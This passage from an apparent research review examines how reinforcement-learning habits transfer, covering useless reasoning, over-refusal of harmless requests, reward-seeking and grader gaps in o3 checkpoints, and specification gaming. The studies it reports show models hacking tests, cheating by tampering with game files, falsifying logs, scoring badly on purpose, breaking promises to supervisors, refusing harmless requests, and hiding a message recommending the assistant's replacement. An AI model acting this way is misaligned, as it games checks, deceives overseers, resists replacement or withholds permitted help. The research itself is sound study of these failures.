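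Models also backtrack on the wrong problems. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) examined models trained on a mix of solutions from two DeepSeek models, some direct and some with backtracking. By default, the trained models reasoned too much on factual questions, where backtracking hurt, and too little on counterfactual arithmetic, where it helped. Changing the first word of the reasoning, for example from "Okay" to "Let", could switch them between the two styles.

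The usefulness hypothesis predicts the reverse of this pattern. But the pattern supports the similarity hypothesis only indirectly, because the comparison did not measure how closely each kind of question resembled the training examples. The models also learned their styles from examples, not directly from reward.

### Reasoning that does not affect the answer

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token in turn and forced the model to answer. If *p_k* is the probability of its final answer after the first *k* of *T* tokens, the causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

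CIR = (1/*T*) Σ_k JS(*p_k*, *p_T*)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. CIR is zero if the model is equally sure of its answer before, during and after reasoning.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with outcome rewards on 40 puzzle tasks. CIR fell on 19 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Changes in CIR did not correlate significantly with changes in accuracy. Tasks that started with higher CIR tended to finish with higher CIR (rank correlation 0.40), so final CIR depended partly on how the model used its reasoning before training.

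A low CIR is ambiguous because CIR averages over the whole text. If the first tenth of the reasoning settles the answer and the rest is padding, CIR will be low even though the model needed that first tenth. To check whether the model needed any of its reasoning, Yu and colleagues trained other copies of it to answer directly. On tasks where CIR was below 0.15 and a second model could seldom work out the answer from the reasoning alone, the copies that answered directly scored about five percentage points higher on average. The model could therefore have done without the reasoning on those tasks. On the other tasks, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher.

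The outcome reward seems not to have depended on whether the model used its reasoning. When the researchers added CIR to the reward, CIR rose and accuracy stayed about the same. CIR also rose when they fine-tuned the model on explanations by o3-mini before RL. On eight tasks where CIR had been close to zero, 64 such explanations raised it to about 0.4 by the end of RL.

These experiments show that useless reasoning can survive training. They don't show that reward created the habit of reasoning on easy puzzles, because the prompt asked for reasoning from the start.

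### Could idle text still help?

Irrelevant text can still help a model reach an answer, because each extra token gives the network another round of computation before it answers. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* describes a 2024 paper by William Merrill and others in which strings of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought. Subbarao Kambhampati, an AI researcher at Arizona State University, compares reasoning text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. His lab found that replacing correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text did not reduce a model's performance on a formal reasoning task.

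If filler helps by giving the model extra computation, it does earn reward and is not useless. An experimenter can test this by comparing the model's accuracy on a sample with the original filler, with meaningless text of the same length, and with the filler deleted. If only deletion lowers accuracy, the benefit comes from the extra computation rather than the words.

Some of the evidence goes against this explanation. On the low-CIR tasks, the copies trained without reasoning did as well as those that reasoned, so neither the words nor the extra computation was necessary. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* reports that making models internally more confident shortened their reasoning while accuracy stayed comparable. The evidence from the loan model is less clear, because its drop in accuracy when forced to answer immediately could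 reflect the loss of extra computation. Quanta Magazine reports work by Weiyan Shi and others on open reasoning models, in which 30% to 60% of reasoning steps had minimal causal impact on answers to maths questions, and removing half the steps barely affected performance.

### Repeated searches

Unnecessary actions can spread in the same way as unnecessary text. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a four-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool. When the reward depended only on how well the answer matched the reference answer, the model made far more searches than it needed, many of them nearly identical. Accuracy did not rise with the extra searches, and Verma stopped the run after about 600 steps.

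According to Verma, an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches increases unless something counteracts it. By this account, searching more is slightly useful on average, even if most individual searches are not. OpenAI's calculator hacking may have had a different cause, since a faulty reward seems to have reinforced the tool use itself.

The evidence is limited. The account gives no search counts for the run. The run also removed several parts of the reward at once, including a bonus for answers that the retrieved pages support and penalties for excessive and repeated searches. Verma began another run that removed only the penalty for excessive searches, but paused it at about step 250, too early to tell whether that penalty was the one that mattered.

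Adding such bonuses and penalties directly to the reward let the model earn reward for good search habits without answering correctly. At one point its training reward was about 0.50, while its accuracy on new questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma therefore multiplied the bonuses and penalties by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises to 0.73 for a perfect one, so an unnecessary search lowers the reward only when the answer is at least partly right. *TACO* addresses the cause more directly by giving each tool call its own reward, based on what the call contributed.

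### Learning to hack from honest solutions

Useless reasoning in one sample can still affect what a model does in others. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (ariana_azarbal, vgillioz and TurnTrout, August 2025) tested this with coding problems that each included an incorrect test. An honest solution would fail that test, while a hack would pass by treating the test's input as a special case.

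The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that required special-casing, and it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions per problem, kept only the honest ones, and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction, using supervised training rather than RL. The model then hacked more on new problems of the same kind than it had before training. Hacking fell when they trained on honest solutions and kept the instruction in the prompt.

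The final code was honest, but the reasoning before it was often about the tests. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned test cases, 32% included an intention to pass them, and 20% identified an incorrect test. Some considered working around the incorrect test before solving the problem properly. These thoughts did not help produce an honest solution, but training made them more likely along with the rest of the sample.

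Training on the same honest solutions increased hacking in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked at high rates. In every model, hacking was still more common than after training with the instruction left in. This would make sense if the reasoning encouraged hacking while the honest code discouraged it, since the code could reduce hacking more in a model that already hacked often.

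The researchers also report that training on honest solutions without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as ordinary training on solutions that were all hacks. This comparison is less striking than it sounds because the ordinary training kept the instruction, and the inoculation experiments showed that prompting for a behaviour can limit how far it spreads.

ariana_azarbal and colleagues attribute the increase in hacking mainly to the model's reasoning. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, thinks the result supports the idea that reward strengthens the computations that led to the reward. One commenter objected that training favours whatever makes the sampled tokens more likely, which need not be the computation that produced them. Evidence that training strengthens written reasoning is therefore not quite evidence for Turner's broader claim.

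Hidden statistical traces of the instruction could also be responsible. Through such subliminal learning, a model earlier picked up a judge's favourite animal from the judge's scores for unrelated lists. Subliminal learning works best between copies of the same model, so the effect on other OpenAI models suggests that it is not the whole explanation. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, which had written the solutions, so hidden traces may have contributed.

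Hacks that the filter missed are unlikely to explain the result, though some readers suspected they did. The dataset had only 146 samples, and the researchers inspected many of them by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automatic judge had missed. They had also seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, where the model picked one of two programs and no judge was needed.

Readers proposed training on the code alone, or on reasoning that another model had rewritten. If hacking still increased without the original reasoning, that reasoning could not be the only cause. In a later comment, ariana_azarbal agreed that researchers should separate the effects of suspicious reasoning and subliminal learning, but warned that this would be difficult. Much of the subliminal effect may lie in the reasoning, so removing the reasoning could remove both effects.

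## Does a rewarded behaviour stop when it stops paying?

Rewarded behaviours often continue after they stop being rewarded, because training weakens a behaviour mainly where the model tries an alternative that gets more reward. A behaviour can stop leading to reward in the middle of a task, when a tool breaks, or between training stages, when developers start rewarding something else. It can also carry over to a new context where it was never useful, such as when a model reasons at length about a trivial question.

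### When a tool fails in the middle of a task

A model's weights do not change during a task, so the model will stop using a failing tool only if it has already learned to try something else after repeated failures.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how reward affects this response. They built text puzzles in which a player has to clear obstacles to leave a room. For example, a locked chest comes with a key and a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a few games the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the player cannot tell from the message whether the key failed by chance or the lock has changed.

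The right response follows from Bayes' rule. If a fraction ν of locks have changed, the probability that this one has changed after *k* failures of the key is

P(changed | *k*) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2^*k*)

With ν at 5%, this probability rises to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one attempt remains, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches.

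Small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, were trained from scratch on nine million games each. The games came from a scripted player that switched tools with exactly the probability given by Bayes' rule, so both what pre-training had taught and the right choice were known. Before RL, the models hedged as the scripted player did, putting 22% of their probability on the hammer after one failure and 56% after two. After GRPO training that rewarded leaving the room within a limited number of moves, the figures were 10% and 77%.

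RL made the models more decisive about keeping the key when it was the better choice and switching when it was not, even though the key earned most of the reward and RL might therefore have made them slower to give it up. On new problems, RL closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible player. Usefulness clearly shaped behaviour here, but this was not transfer, because the training rewarded the models in the same kind of situation.

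### How often the alternative has to appear

RL did not teach the models to switch from the key to the hammer when they had rarely seen anyone do it. Adding games by a second player made the switch rarer, because this player kept trying the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to win. When the switch appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten runs learned it with GRPO groups of 4 or 16 attempts. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. RL also reduced the small probability that the models gave to the hammer by between a quarter and a half.

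Sampling explains this. If the lock has changed, only an attempt that uses the hammer can win, so a group teaches switching only if it contains at least one such win. If each attempt wins this way with probability *q*, the share of groups of *N* attempts with at least one win is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*N*

The table applies this to groups of 16, assuming that the alternative wins whenever the model tries it.

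| How often the model tries the alternative | Groups with at least one win | Groups needed to expect 35 with a win |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | about 2,200 |
| 1% | 15% | about 240 |
| 5% | 56% | about 60 |

The last column uses 35 because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a run with 35 successful groups had an even chance of learning to switch. The chance was one in ten with about 10 successful groups and nine in ten with about 80. They fitted this relationship to 400 runs, calculating the expected number of successful groups from each model before its RL began. The table counts only problems where the lock has changed, which made up one in twenty of the problems in these puzzles, so a run would need about twenty times as many groups in total.

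The count also explains why larger groups did worse with the same number of attempts. They are more likely to contain several wins, and a second win in the same group adds little. With 102,400 attempts, only one of ten runs learned to switch with groups of 256, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4 or 16. Repeating problems helped because each repeat forms a new group. When the researchers showed the same 400 problems eight times instead of once, all ten runs learned to switch.

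To check whether the number of successful groups predicted the outcome across training recipes, the researchers repeated seven of their tests under 13 recipes, for a total of 910 runs. The recipes differed in learning rate, optimiser, GRPO version and model size, which ranged from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters. The number of successful groups a run needed varied with the recipe. For example, a lower learning rate required two to three times as many. But under every recipe, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems.

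RL can therefore teach a model to switch only if the model already switches sometimes, but how often it must do so depends on the amount of training. With four to eight times more training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, almost exactly as predicted from the count. When a habit persists, training may simply have ended before the alternative was rewarded often enough.

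Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 138 learned to switch to the alternative tool on none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 learned to do so on all nine, and only 19 fell in between. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle during RL, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points because the reward for switching on other obstacles carried over. Both hypotheses predict this carry-over, because the obstacles shared the same structure and switching was useful on all of them.

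These models had learned a language of only 108 tokens, so the threshold of 35 probably does not apply to ordinary language models. OLMo-3-7B, an open model trained on ordinary text, could not play whole games reliably enough for the researchers to apply RL, but they tested it on single decisions. After one failure, the final version switched tools 95% of the time when its association between obstacle and tool was weak and 74% when it was strong. This suggests that strong pre-trained associations make habits more persistent, although the model was also less likely to choose the alternative tool for strongly associated obstacles before any failure.

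### When later training rewards something else

Later training can remove a behaviour that is still useful, as the Alice and Bob experiment showed. It can also leave an old habit in place long after its reward has ended. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) demonstrated this persistence in agents that navigate mazes.

Brown and Young rewarded each agent for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different object as the goal. After training, they put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never been part of a goal.

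The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young used three-quarters of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent, much like a chess rating. On the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the agent's preferred object about 90% of the time.

Early preferences often persisted. An agent that learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, agents also learned less about the new feature. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more strongly, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Since it already approached red objects, it had less need to learn about the new shape.

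### A model of what persists

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients, which simulates training with ten numbers instead of the 4.8 million weights in each agent's network. It gives an object the value

*v* = φ · *S***w**

Here φ lists the object's features, and **w** holds the ten numbers that training changes. *S* is a fixed table of how easily the network learns each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. When only one object is available, the agent goes to it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*v*)). Simulated training adjusts **w** until the value of the current goal reaches a fixed level, about 1.4 in the fitted model.

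The next table shows a simplified case in which the agent learns every feature equally easily, never confuses one feature with another, and starts with all values at zero.

| Feature | After red diamond | After red diamond, then red cross | After red cross only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 1.05 | 0.70 |
| Diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

When the second stage starts, the red cross already has a value of 0.70 because it is red. Training has to add only another 0.70, which it splits equally between red and cross. The cross therefore gains half as much as it would have without the first stage, while the diamond keeps its full value. Given a blue diamond and a blue cross, this agent would usually choose the diamond, even though its latest training rewarded a cross.

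In the full method, training on a goal with features φ raises the value of another object, with features φ′, in proportion to

φ′ · *SS*ᵀφ

Like the inner product that approximates transfer in a language model, this measures learned similarity but not whether reaching the second object is rewarded.

A single set of 57 fitted numbers described all 298 agents in the study reasonably well. The average prediction error was 0.151, where zero is perfect and random guesses scored 0.368. A version that considered only the last stage of training had an error of 0.204, so the earlier stage mattered. A version that included both stages but ignored their order did almost as well as the full method, with an error of 0.153, so the order of training had a small effect overall. Each agent was trained only once, with a single type of network.

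The old goal was usually absent in the second stage of training, so agents had little reason to lose their preference for it. According to Brown and Young's equations, training with an unrewarded object in view lowers that object's value. This suggests that developers who want to remove a habit should train the model in situations that still trigger it, and reward a different behaviour there.

The maze agents learned from images and had no language pre-training, so habits can persist without it. Persistence in a language model is therefore weak evidence on its own for the similarity hypothesis. Researchers would also have to show that pre-training influenced which habits lasted. Similarity in the maze agents still depended on what the network had learned. They generalised more by shape than by colour, as image networks often do, and they generalised least by black, which was also the colour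 of the maze walls.

### Long reasoning on easy questions

Reasoning models learn to think at length on hard problems and often do the same on trivial ones. *OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on easy questions, such as the length in centimetres of a one-metre steel rod. Most of the thinking models used more than 1,300 tokens of reasoning per question, although OpenAI's o3 used 235 and its open model GPT-OSS-120B used 154. The table shows four of the models that could answer with or without thinking.

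| Model | Thinking tokens | Accuracy with thinking | Accuracy without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1,519 | 93.8% | 89.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,588 | 98.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 1,632 | 98.3% | 96.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 99.3% | 97.4% |

Thinking raised these four models' accuracy on these questions by one to five percentage points, although Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that it did not improve performance. Long reasoning was therefore slightly useful, but it used a lot of computation.

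The length of the reasoning seemed to depend on superficial features. Models reasoned for longer when a question had a numerical answer, even if the answer was a simple fact, and in four of five models the extra reasoning did not improve accuracy. Each irrelevant option added to a multiple-choice question lengthened the reasoning by about 42 tokens. The researchers suggest that training on mathematics leads models to treat numbers as a sign that a question needs calculation. This fits the similarity hypothesis, but they did not compare the models before and after that training.

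*Shorter but not Worse* (Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different cause. Developers often leave easy problems out of RL because these rarely produce updates. The remaining problems need long solutions, so the model rarely earns reward for a short one. When Bounhar and colleagues kept moderately easy problems and gave them extra weight, a four-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote solutions about half as long, with the same accuracy on a mathematics competition.

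Training did not penalise length directly, but it cut off any solution that reached 16,000 tokens, and unfinished solutions received no reward. At the start of training, the limit cut off more than 15% of solutions, so it discouraged long reasoning.

Other remedies reduce overthinking but lower accuracy on hard problems. Aggarwal and colleagues found that telling Qwen3 models not to overthink cut reasoning on easy questions by 23% without reducing accuracy on them, and lowered accuracy on hard problems by about one point. Training Qwen3-8B with L1, which rewards the model for keeping to a length target, cut reasoning on easy questions by 45% but lowered accuracy on hard problems from 47.7% to 34.6%.

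AdaptThink, which also includes length in the reward, did better with a smaller model. It reduced reasoning on easy mathematics questions by 82%, from 1,172 tokens to 211, and slightly improved accuracy on hard problems. Outside mathematics, the reduction was only 37%. Short answers would have been just as useful on easy questions in other subjects, so the smaller reduction is some evidence that a habit of brevity, like one of long reasoning, spreads less to dissimilar tasks.

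*TuringSpace* (late 2026) tested ten models on interactive visual puzzles and found large differences in how much their thinking increased with difficulty. GPT-6 Astra produced 2.3 times as much thinking on the hardest quarter of tasks as on the easiest, and Claude Fable 5.1 produced twice as much. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max hardly adjusted, with ratios of at most 1.07. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate with only 319 thinking tokens per attempt, while Kimi K3 used about 24,000 and succeeded 32% of the time.

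Some models now often skip reasoning. In the computer-use tasks of *CLASHarness* (2026), Claude Opus 5 made 95% of its tool calls without any reasoning tokens at its lowest effort setting and 76% at its highest. GPT-5.6 Terra did so for less than 1% of its calls at every setting. Training models to reason therefore does not inevitably make them reason at length on easy steps, but these figures do not show which changes in training reduced such reasoning.

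### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and they often refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. Refusing these harmless requests is useless, so they are a good test of whether similarity alone can spread a behaviour.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, varied the similarity directly. They removed the harmful intent from the harmful requests used in safety training. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became a question about retrieving documents legally. They then rewrote the harmless versions in three steps, each less like the original. The table shows how often an uncensored version of Llama 3 refused these harmless requests before and after supervised training on a mix of harmful requests paired with refusals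 and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers. We calculated the shifts in log-odds from their figures.

| Harmless request | Refused before | Refused after | Shift in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent removed | 3.6% | 71.4% | 4.2 |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 70.6% | 4.3 |
| Looser paraphrase | 3.2% | 64.3% | 4.0 |
| Most distant version | 2.0% | 45.4% | 3.7 |

Refusals became less common as the requests became less similar, as the similarity hypothesis predicts. The usefulness hypothesis does not explain this, because refusing was equally pointless throughout. However, the decline looks smaller in log-odds than in percentages, and refusals were still common for the least similar requests. The rewriting also made requests shorter and vaguer, which could have affected the results.

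The training also spread refusals to requests that had nothing to do with crime. The model refused 96% of school maths problems, even though its training included about 22,000 ordinary requests with helpful answers. When Xue and colleagues replaced these with 248 harmless requests that closely matched the harmful ones, refusals of maths problems fell to 1%. The model had probably been using style or wording to separate harmful requests from ordinary ones. The matched examples made those cues unreliable, much as Cruz and colleagues' additional prompts stopped a model from relying on a spurious feature.

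Even after this improvement, the model refused 59% of harmless requests on a difficult test designed to provoke mistaken refusals. It also complied with harmful requests more often, with the rate on one test rising from 1.4% to 8.0%.

In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) reduced the similarity between a model's representations of harmful requests and harmless lookalikes before safety training. They first measured how similar the two groups were with the neural tangent kernel, the same kind of gradient inner product that approximates transfer. The similarity was high, and ordinary safety training hardly changed it. They then added a training stage that pushed the model's internal representations of the two groups apart without teaching it how to answer either. After the same safety training, models given this extra stage answered more harmless lookalikes than models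 without it.

| Model | Lookalikes answered, ordinary training | Lookalikes answered, with extra stage | Safe responses to harmful requests, ordinary training | Safe responses to harmful requests, with extra stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The lookalikes in the table come from OR-Bench, a test that Lu and colleagues did not use in the extra stage. Reducing the similarity reduced the transfer while the later safety training stayed the same, which is strong evidence for the internal-representation version of the similarity hypothesis. The extra stage slightly lowered scores on some tests of general knowledge. Lu and colleagues trace the original similarity to pre-training, but they did not vary pre-training.

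Training on correctly labelled lookalikes does not always stop a model from refusing harmless requests. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) compared gradients in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found that the update from a harmful example aligned more closely with refusing a harmless lookalike than with answering it. Harmful examples can therefore push the model towards refusing the lookalike even when other examples teach it to answer. The updates from different harmful examples also point in similar directions, so their effects add up. The researchers removed these shared directions from the updates for harmless lookalikes and trained the model to represent the two kinds of request differently, which reduced mistaken refusals while preserving safety.

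Deployed models now seldom refuse harmless requests on the older tests of mistaken refusal. In August 2026, Jordan gave six production models prompts from ten public collections and found that they scored close to the maximum on the classic tests (*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, 2026). Developers may have corrected the kinds of mistake that these tests made familiar without removing the broader tendency to refuse requests that merely sound harmful.

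## When does transfer follow what is rewarded in the new context?

Transfer can follow usefulness if a model has learned the more general strategy of working out what will earn reward and then doing it. This reward-seeking is the most serious challenge to the similarity hypothesis. A reward-seeking model that expected a grader to check facts would search before writing the retiring official's poem. It would not search before doing a sum it could already do, unless it expected credit for searching.

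### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Ordinary behaviour seldom reveals reward-seeking. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks the grader's approval acts just like one that follows the developers' intentions. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, separated the two by using synthetic document fine-tuning to change what models believed about graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader prefers.

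The method trains two copies of a model on documents with opposite facts. In the first copy's documents, graders prefer one coding style, such as double quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. Both copies then do the same coding tasks. If *f* is the style, *G* the grader and *D* the other authority, the grader gap is

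rate of *f* (*G* prefers *f*, *D* prefers the opposite) − rate of *f* (*G* prefers the opposite, *D* prefers *f*)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference. Højmark and colleagues also calculate the gap in log-odds so that styles with different base rates can be compared.

The experiment includes a second authority because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, the researchers took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which EU law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership wanted that style too.

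To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS-120B to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps correctly identified the authority each version was trained to please every time. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because GPT-OSS-120B already favoured graders before this training.

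### The grader gap during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from an RL run that built the capabilities of OpenAI's o3. None of the checkpoints had received safety training. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to test three style choices and four authorities (graders, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation).

Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other three authorities grew during training. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

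The researchers then tested honesty instead of style. In one test, the model could finish a coding task only with a tool it had just promised a supervisor not to use. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In each condition, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

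This is strong evidence against a version of the similarity hypothesis in which usefulness plays no role. Both copies of each checkpoint faced the same tasks, so the tasks' similarity to the RL training cannot explain why the copies behaved differently. The copies had learned different things about which behaviour earns reward. However, usefulness here means expected approval from a grader, which is not the same as helping the user.

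Association could still explain the rise. RL on coding may have led the model to associate coding tasks more strongly with graders than with users or EU law, so that later checkpoints recalled more of the material about graders. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including better absorption of the documents and longer reasoning, and found that none adequately accounted for the rise. The evidence comes from one RL run and mostly from short programming tasks.

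### What safety training changed

Højmark and colleagues did not measure the grader gap in o3 after its safety training. The best available evidence on the effects of that training is OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), which followed the same RL run to the released model. Metagaming means reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model has been given. It is not quite reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

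| Test | Metagaming, late RL checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late RL checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Deliberately scoring badly | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Metagaming barely changed on one test, more than doubled on another and almost disappeared on the third. The drop on the third test may mean that the model learned to be honest for its own sake, or that it learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI had not yet found a way to tell which.

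*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test in which the reduction in reward-seeking is clearer. The prompt asks for an odd or even number, while a stray line of metadata offers a reward for the opposite. The late RL checkpoint followed the metadata more often than either the early checkpoint or the released o3. Safety training therefore seems to have reduced reward-seeking in some contexts without removing it. These uneven results would be surprising if reward-seeking were a single drive that operated equally in all contexts.

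### When an honest hint costs points

If models weigh the benefits of cheating, they should cheat more as the honest alternative becomes more expensive. Gerson and Aditya tested this with chess and with noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board, with four in a row needed to win. The model gained 10 points for a win and lost 1 for a draw or a loss. It could buy a hint revealing the best move, or cheat by tampering with the game's files. It first lost a practice game, which showed that the opponent was strong.

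GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro took fewer hints and cheated more as the point penalty for a hint rose. The share of hints among attempts that ended in either a hint or a cheat fell roughly linearly. When the penalty was 11 points, a win with one hint scored −1, the same as a loss, and these models almost never took one. Three weaker models, o3-mini and the two sizes of GPT-OSS, often still did.

The stronger models therefore responded to usefulness even though only a number in the prompt had changed. But points alone do not explain their choices, because cheating carried no penalty and a model that only maximised its score would never have accepted a penalty for a hint. Gerson and Aditya suggest that an implicit reluctance to cheat may have offset the incentive to score points. They ran only 20 attempts at each penalty level and did not compare models before and after RL, so the experiment does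 not show that reward training produced this sensitivity.

The models' estimate of usefulness also depended on how they got information about the opponent. After losing the practice game, o3 bought more hints and cheated more than after winning it. Most of this difference disappeared when the prompt only stated the result of a practice game. For GPT-5, the difference became smaller but remained.

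*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found a similar effect of difficulty in text-based games. For most of the five models tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, cheating became steadily more common as the games got harder. When models kept a memory between games, those that had cheated tended to cheat again. This could be persistence, or the models could have reused an exploit because they remembered that it worked.

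### Specification gaming in unfamiliar settings

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides a before-and-after comparison. Specification gaming means scoring well through actions that developers or users did not intend. The researchers built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer-service model can avoid sending angry customers the link for rating its performance. In another, an email assistant can hide a message that recommends replacing the assistant.

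In each of four pairs of open models, the second model was the first after further training centred on RL for reasoning. Specification gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% in relative terms. Averaged across models, it rose in all but one of the settings. The RL had included maths and coding problems, and some models had also trained on a broader set of tasks. Few of those tasks are likely to have resembled withholding a rating link, so this result favours reward-seeking over narrow coding habits as the explanation.

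However, the increase was much larger in the coding settings, averaging 301% compared with 43% elsewhere. The similarity hypothesis predicts a difference in this direction, but relative increases can exaggerate it. For example, a rise from 5% to 20% is a 300% increase and a rise from 60% to 88% is an increase of about 47%, yet the two are almost the same shift in log-odds. Some of the original models were also not capable enough to cheat in the more complicated settings, such as a data-entry task that counts as coding, so greater competence could explain part of the increase.

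Reasoning effort had a weak effect. All six frontier models tested at different effort levels gamed specifications more at high effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. The two Claude models gamed as much or more with no reasoning, which suggests that some of this behaviour does not depend on written reasoning.

Telling models not to use a particular exploit reduced gaming in all but one model. It almost eliminated gaming in a sales setting but had less effect on coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not determine how much of the gaming came from exploits that had earned reward in training, and how much from the general style of reasoning that RL encourages. This is close to the question of whether a specific behaviour transferred or the models were seeking reward.

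### When training favours reward-seeking

A model can earn high reward without ever thinking about reward, by learning good habits for each task. A toy model shows when reward-seeking might win instead. Let *p* be how often the model reasons about reward on a task. Let *G* be its average reward when it does so, and *H* its average reward when it relies on habits specific to the task. Its overall average reward is

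*pG* + (1 − *p*)*H*

As in the earlier formula for cheating, a policy-gradient update pushes up the log-odds of reward-seeking in proportion to

*p*(1 − *p*)(*G* − *H*)

The push toward reward-seeking is tiny when reward-seeking is rare, and it ends when *H* reaches *G*. Habits improve with practice, so on a single task where reward-seeking starts out rare, *H* will usually reach *G* before reward-seeking becomes common.

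Training on many tasks can change the outcome. Suppose there are *N* similar tasks, and updates to reward-seeking carry over fully between them while updates to habits do not carry over at all. Reward-seeking then receives *N* times the push, but each habit still improves only through practice on its own task. While *p* is small, 1/*p* falls at a rate of about *N*(*G* − *H*), so reward-seeking becomes common if

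*N* · *A* > 1/*p*₀

approximately, where *p*₀ is the starting frequency and *A* is the advantage *G* − *H* added up over the time that the habits take to catch up. If *A* is 10 in suitable units, reward-seeking needs about 10 tasks to take over from a starting frequency of 1%, and about 1,000 tasks from a starting frequency of 0.01%.

RL therefore favours reward-seeking when tasks are diverse, updates carry over between them, and the model already reasons about reward fairly often. Pre-training affects the last condition because it influences how often a model thinks about graders before RL begins. In simulations where updates carry over less between dissimilar tasks, diversity still favours reward-seeking, as long as reward-seeking carries over at least as well as the habits do.

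The toy model makes strong assumptions. It treats every output as either reward-seeking or habit, although a reward-seeking model would presumably also use its task-specific skills, which would make reward-seeking easier to learn. It also ignores length penalties, which would discourage extra reasoning about graders. Testing the toy model would require language models in which researchers can measure *p*, *G*, *H* and the transfer between tasks.

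### Is reward-seeking itself a reinforced behaviour?

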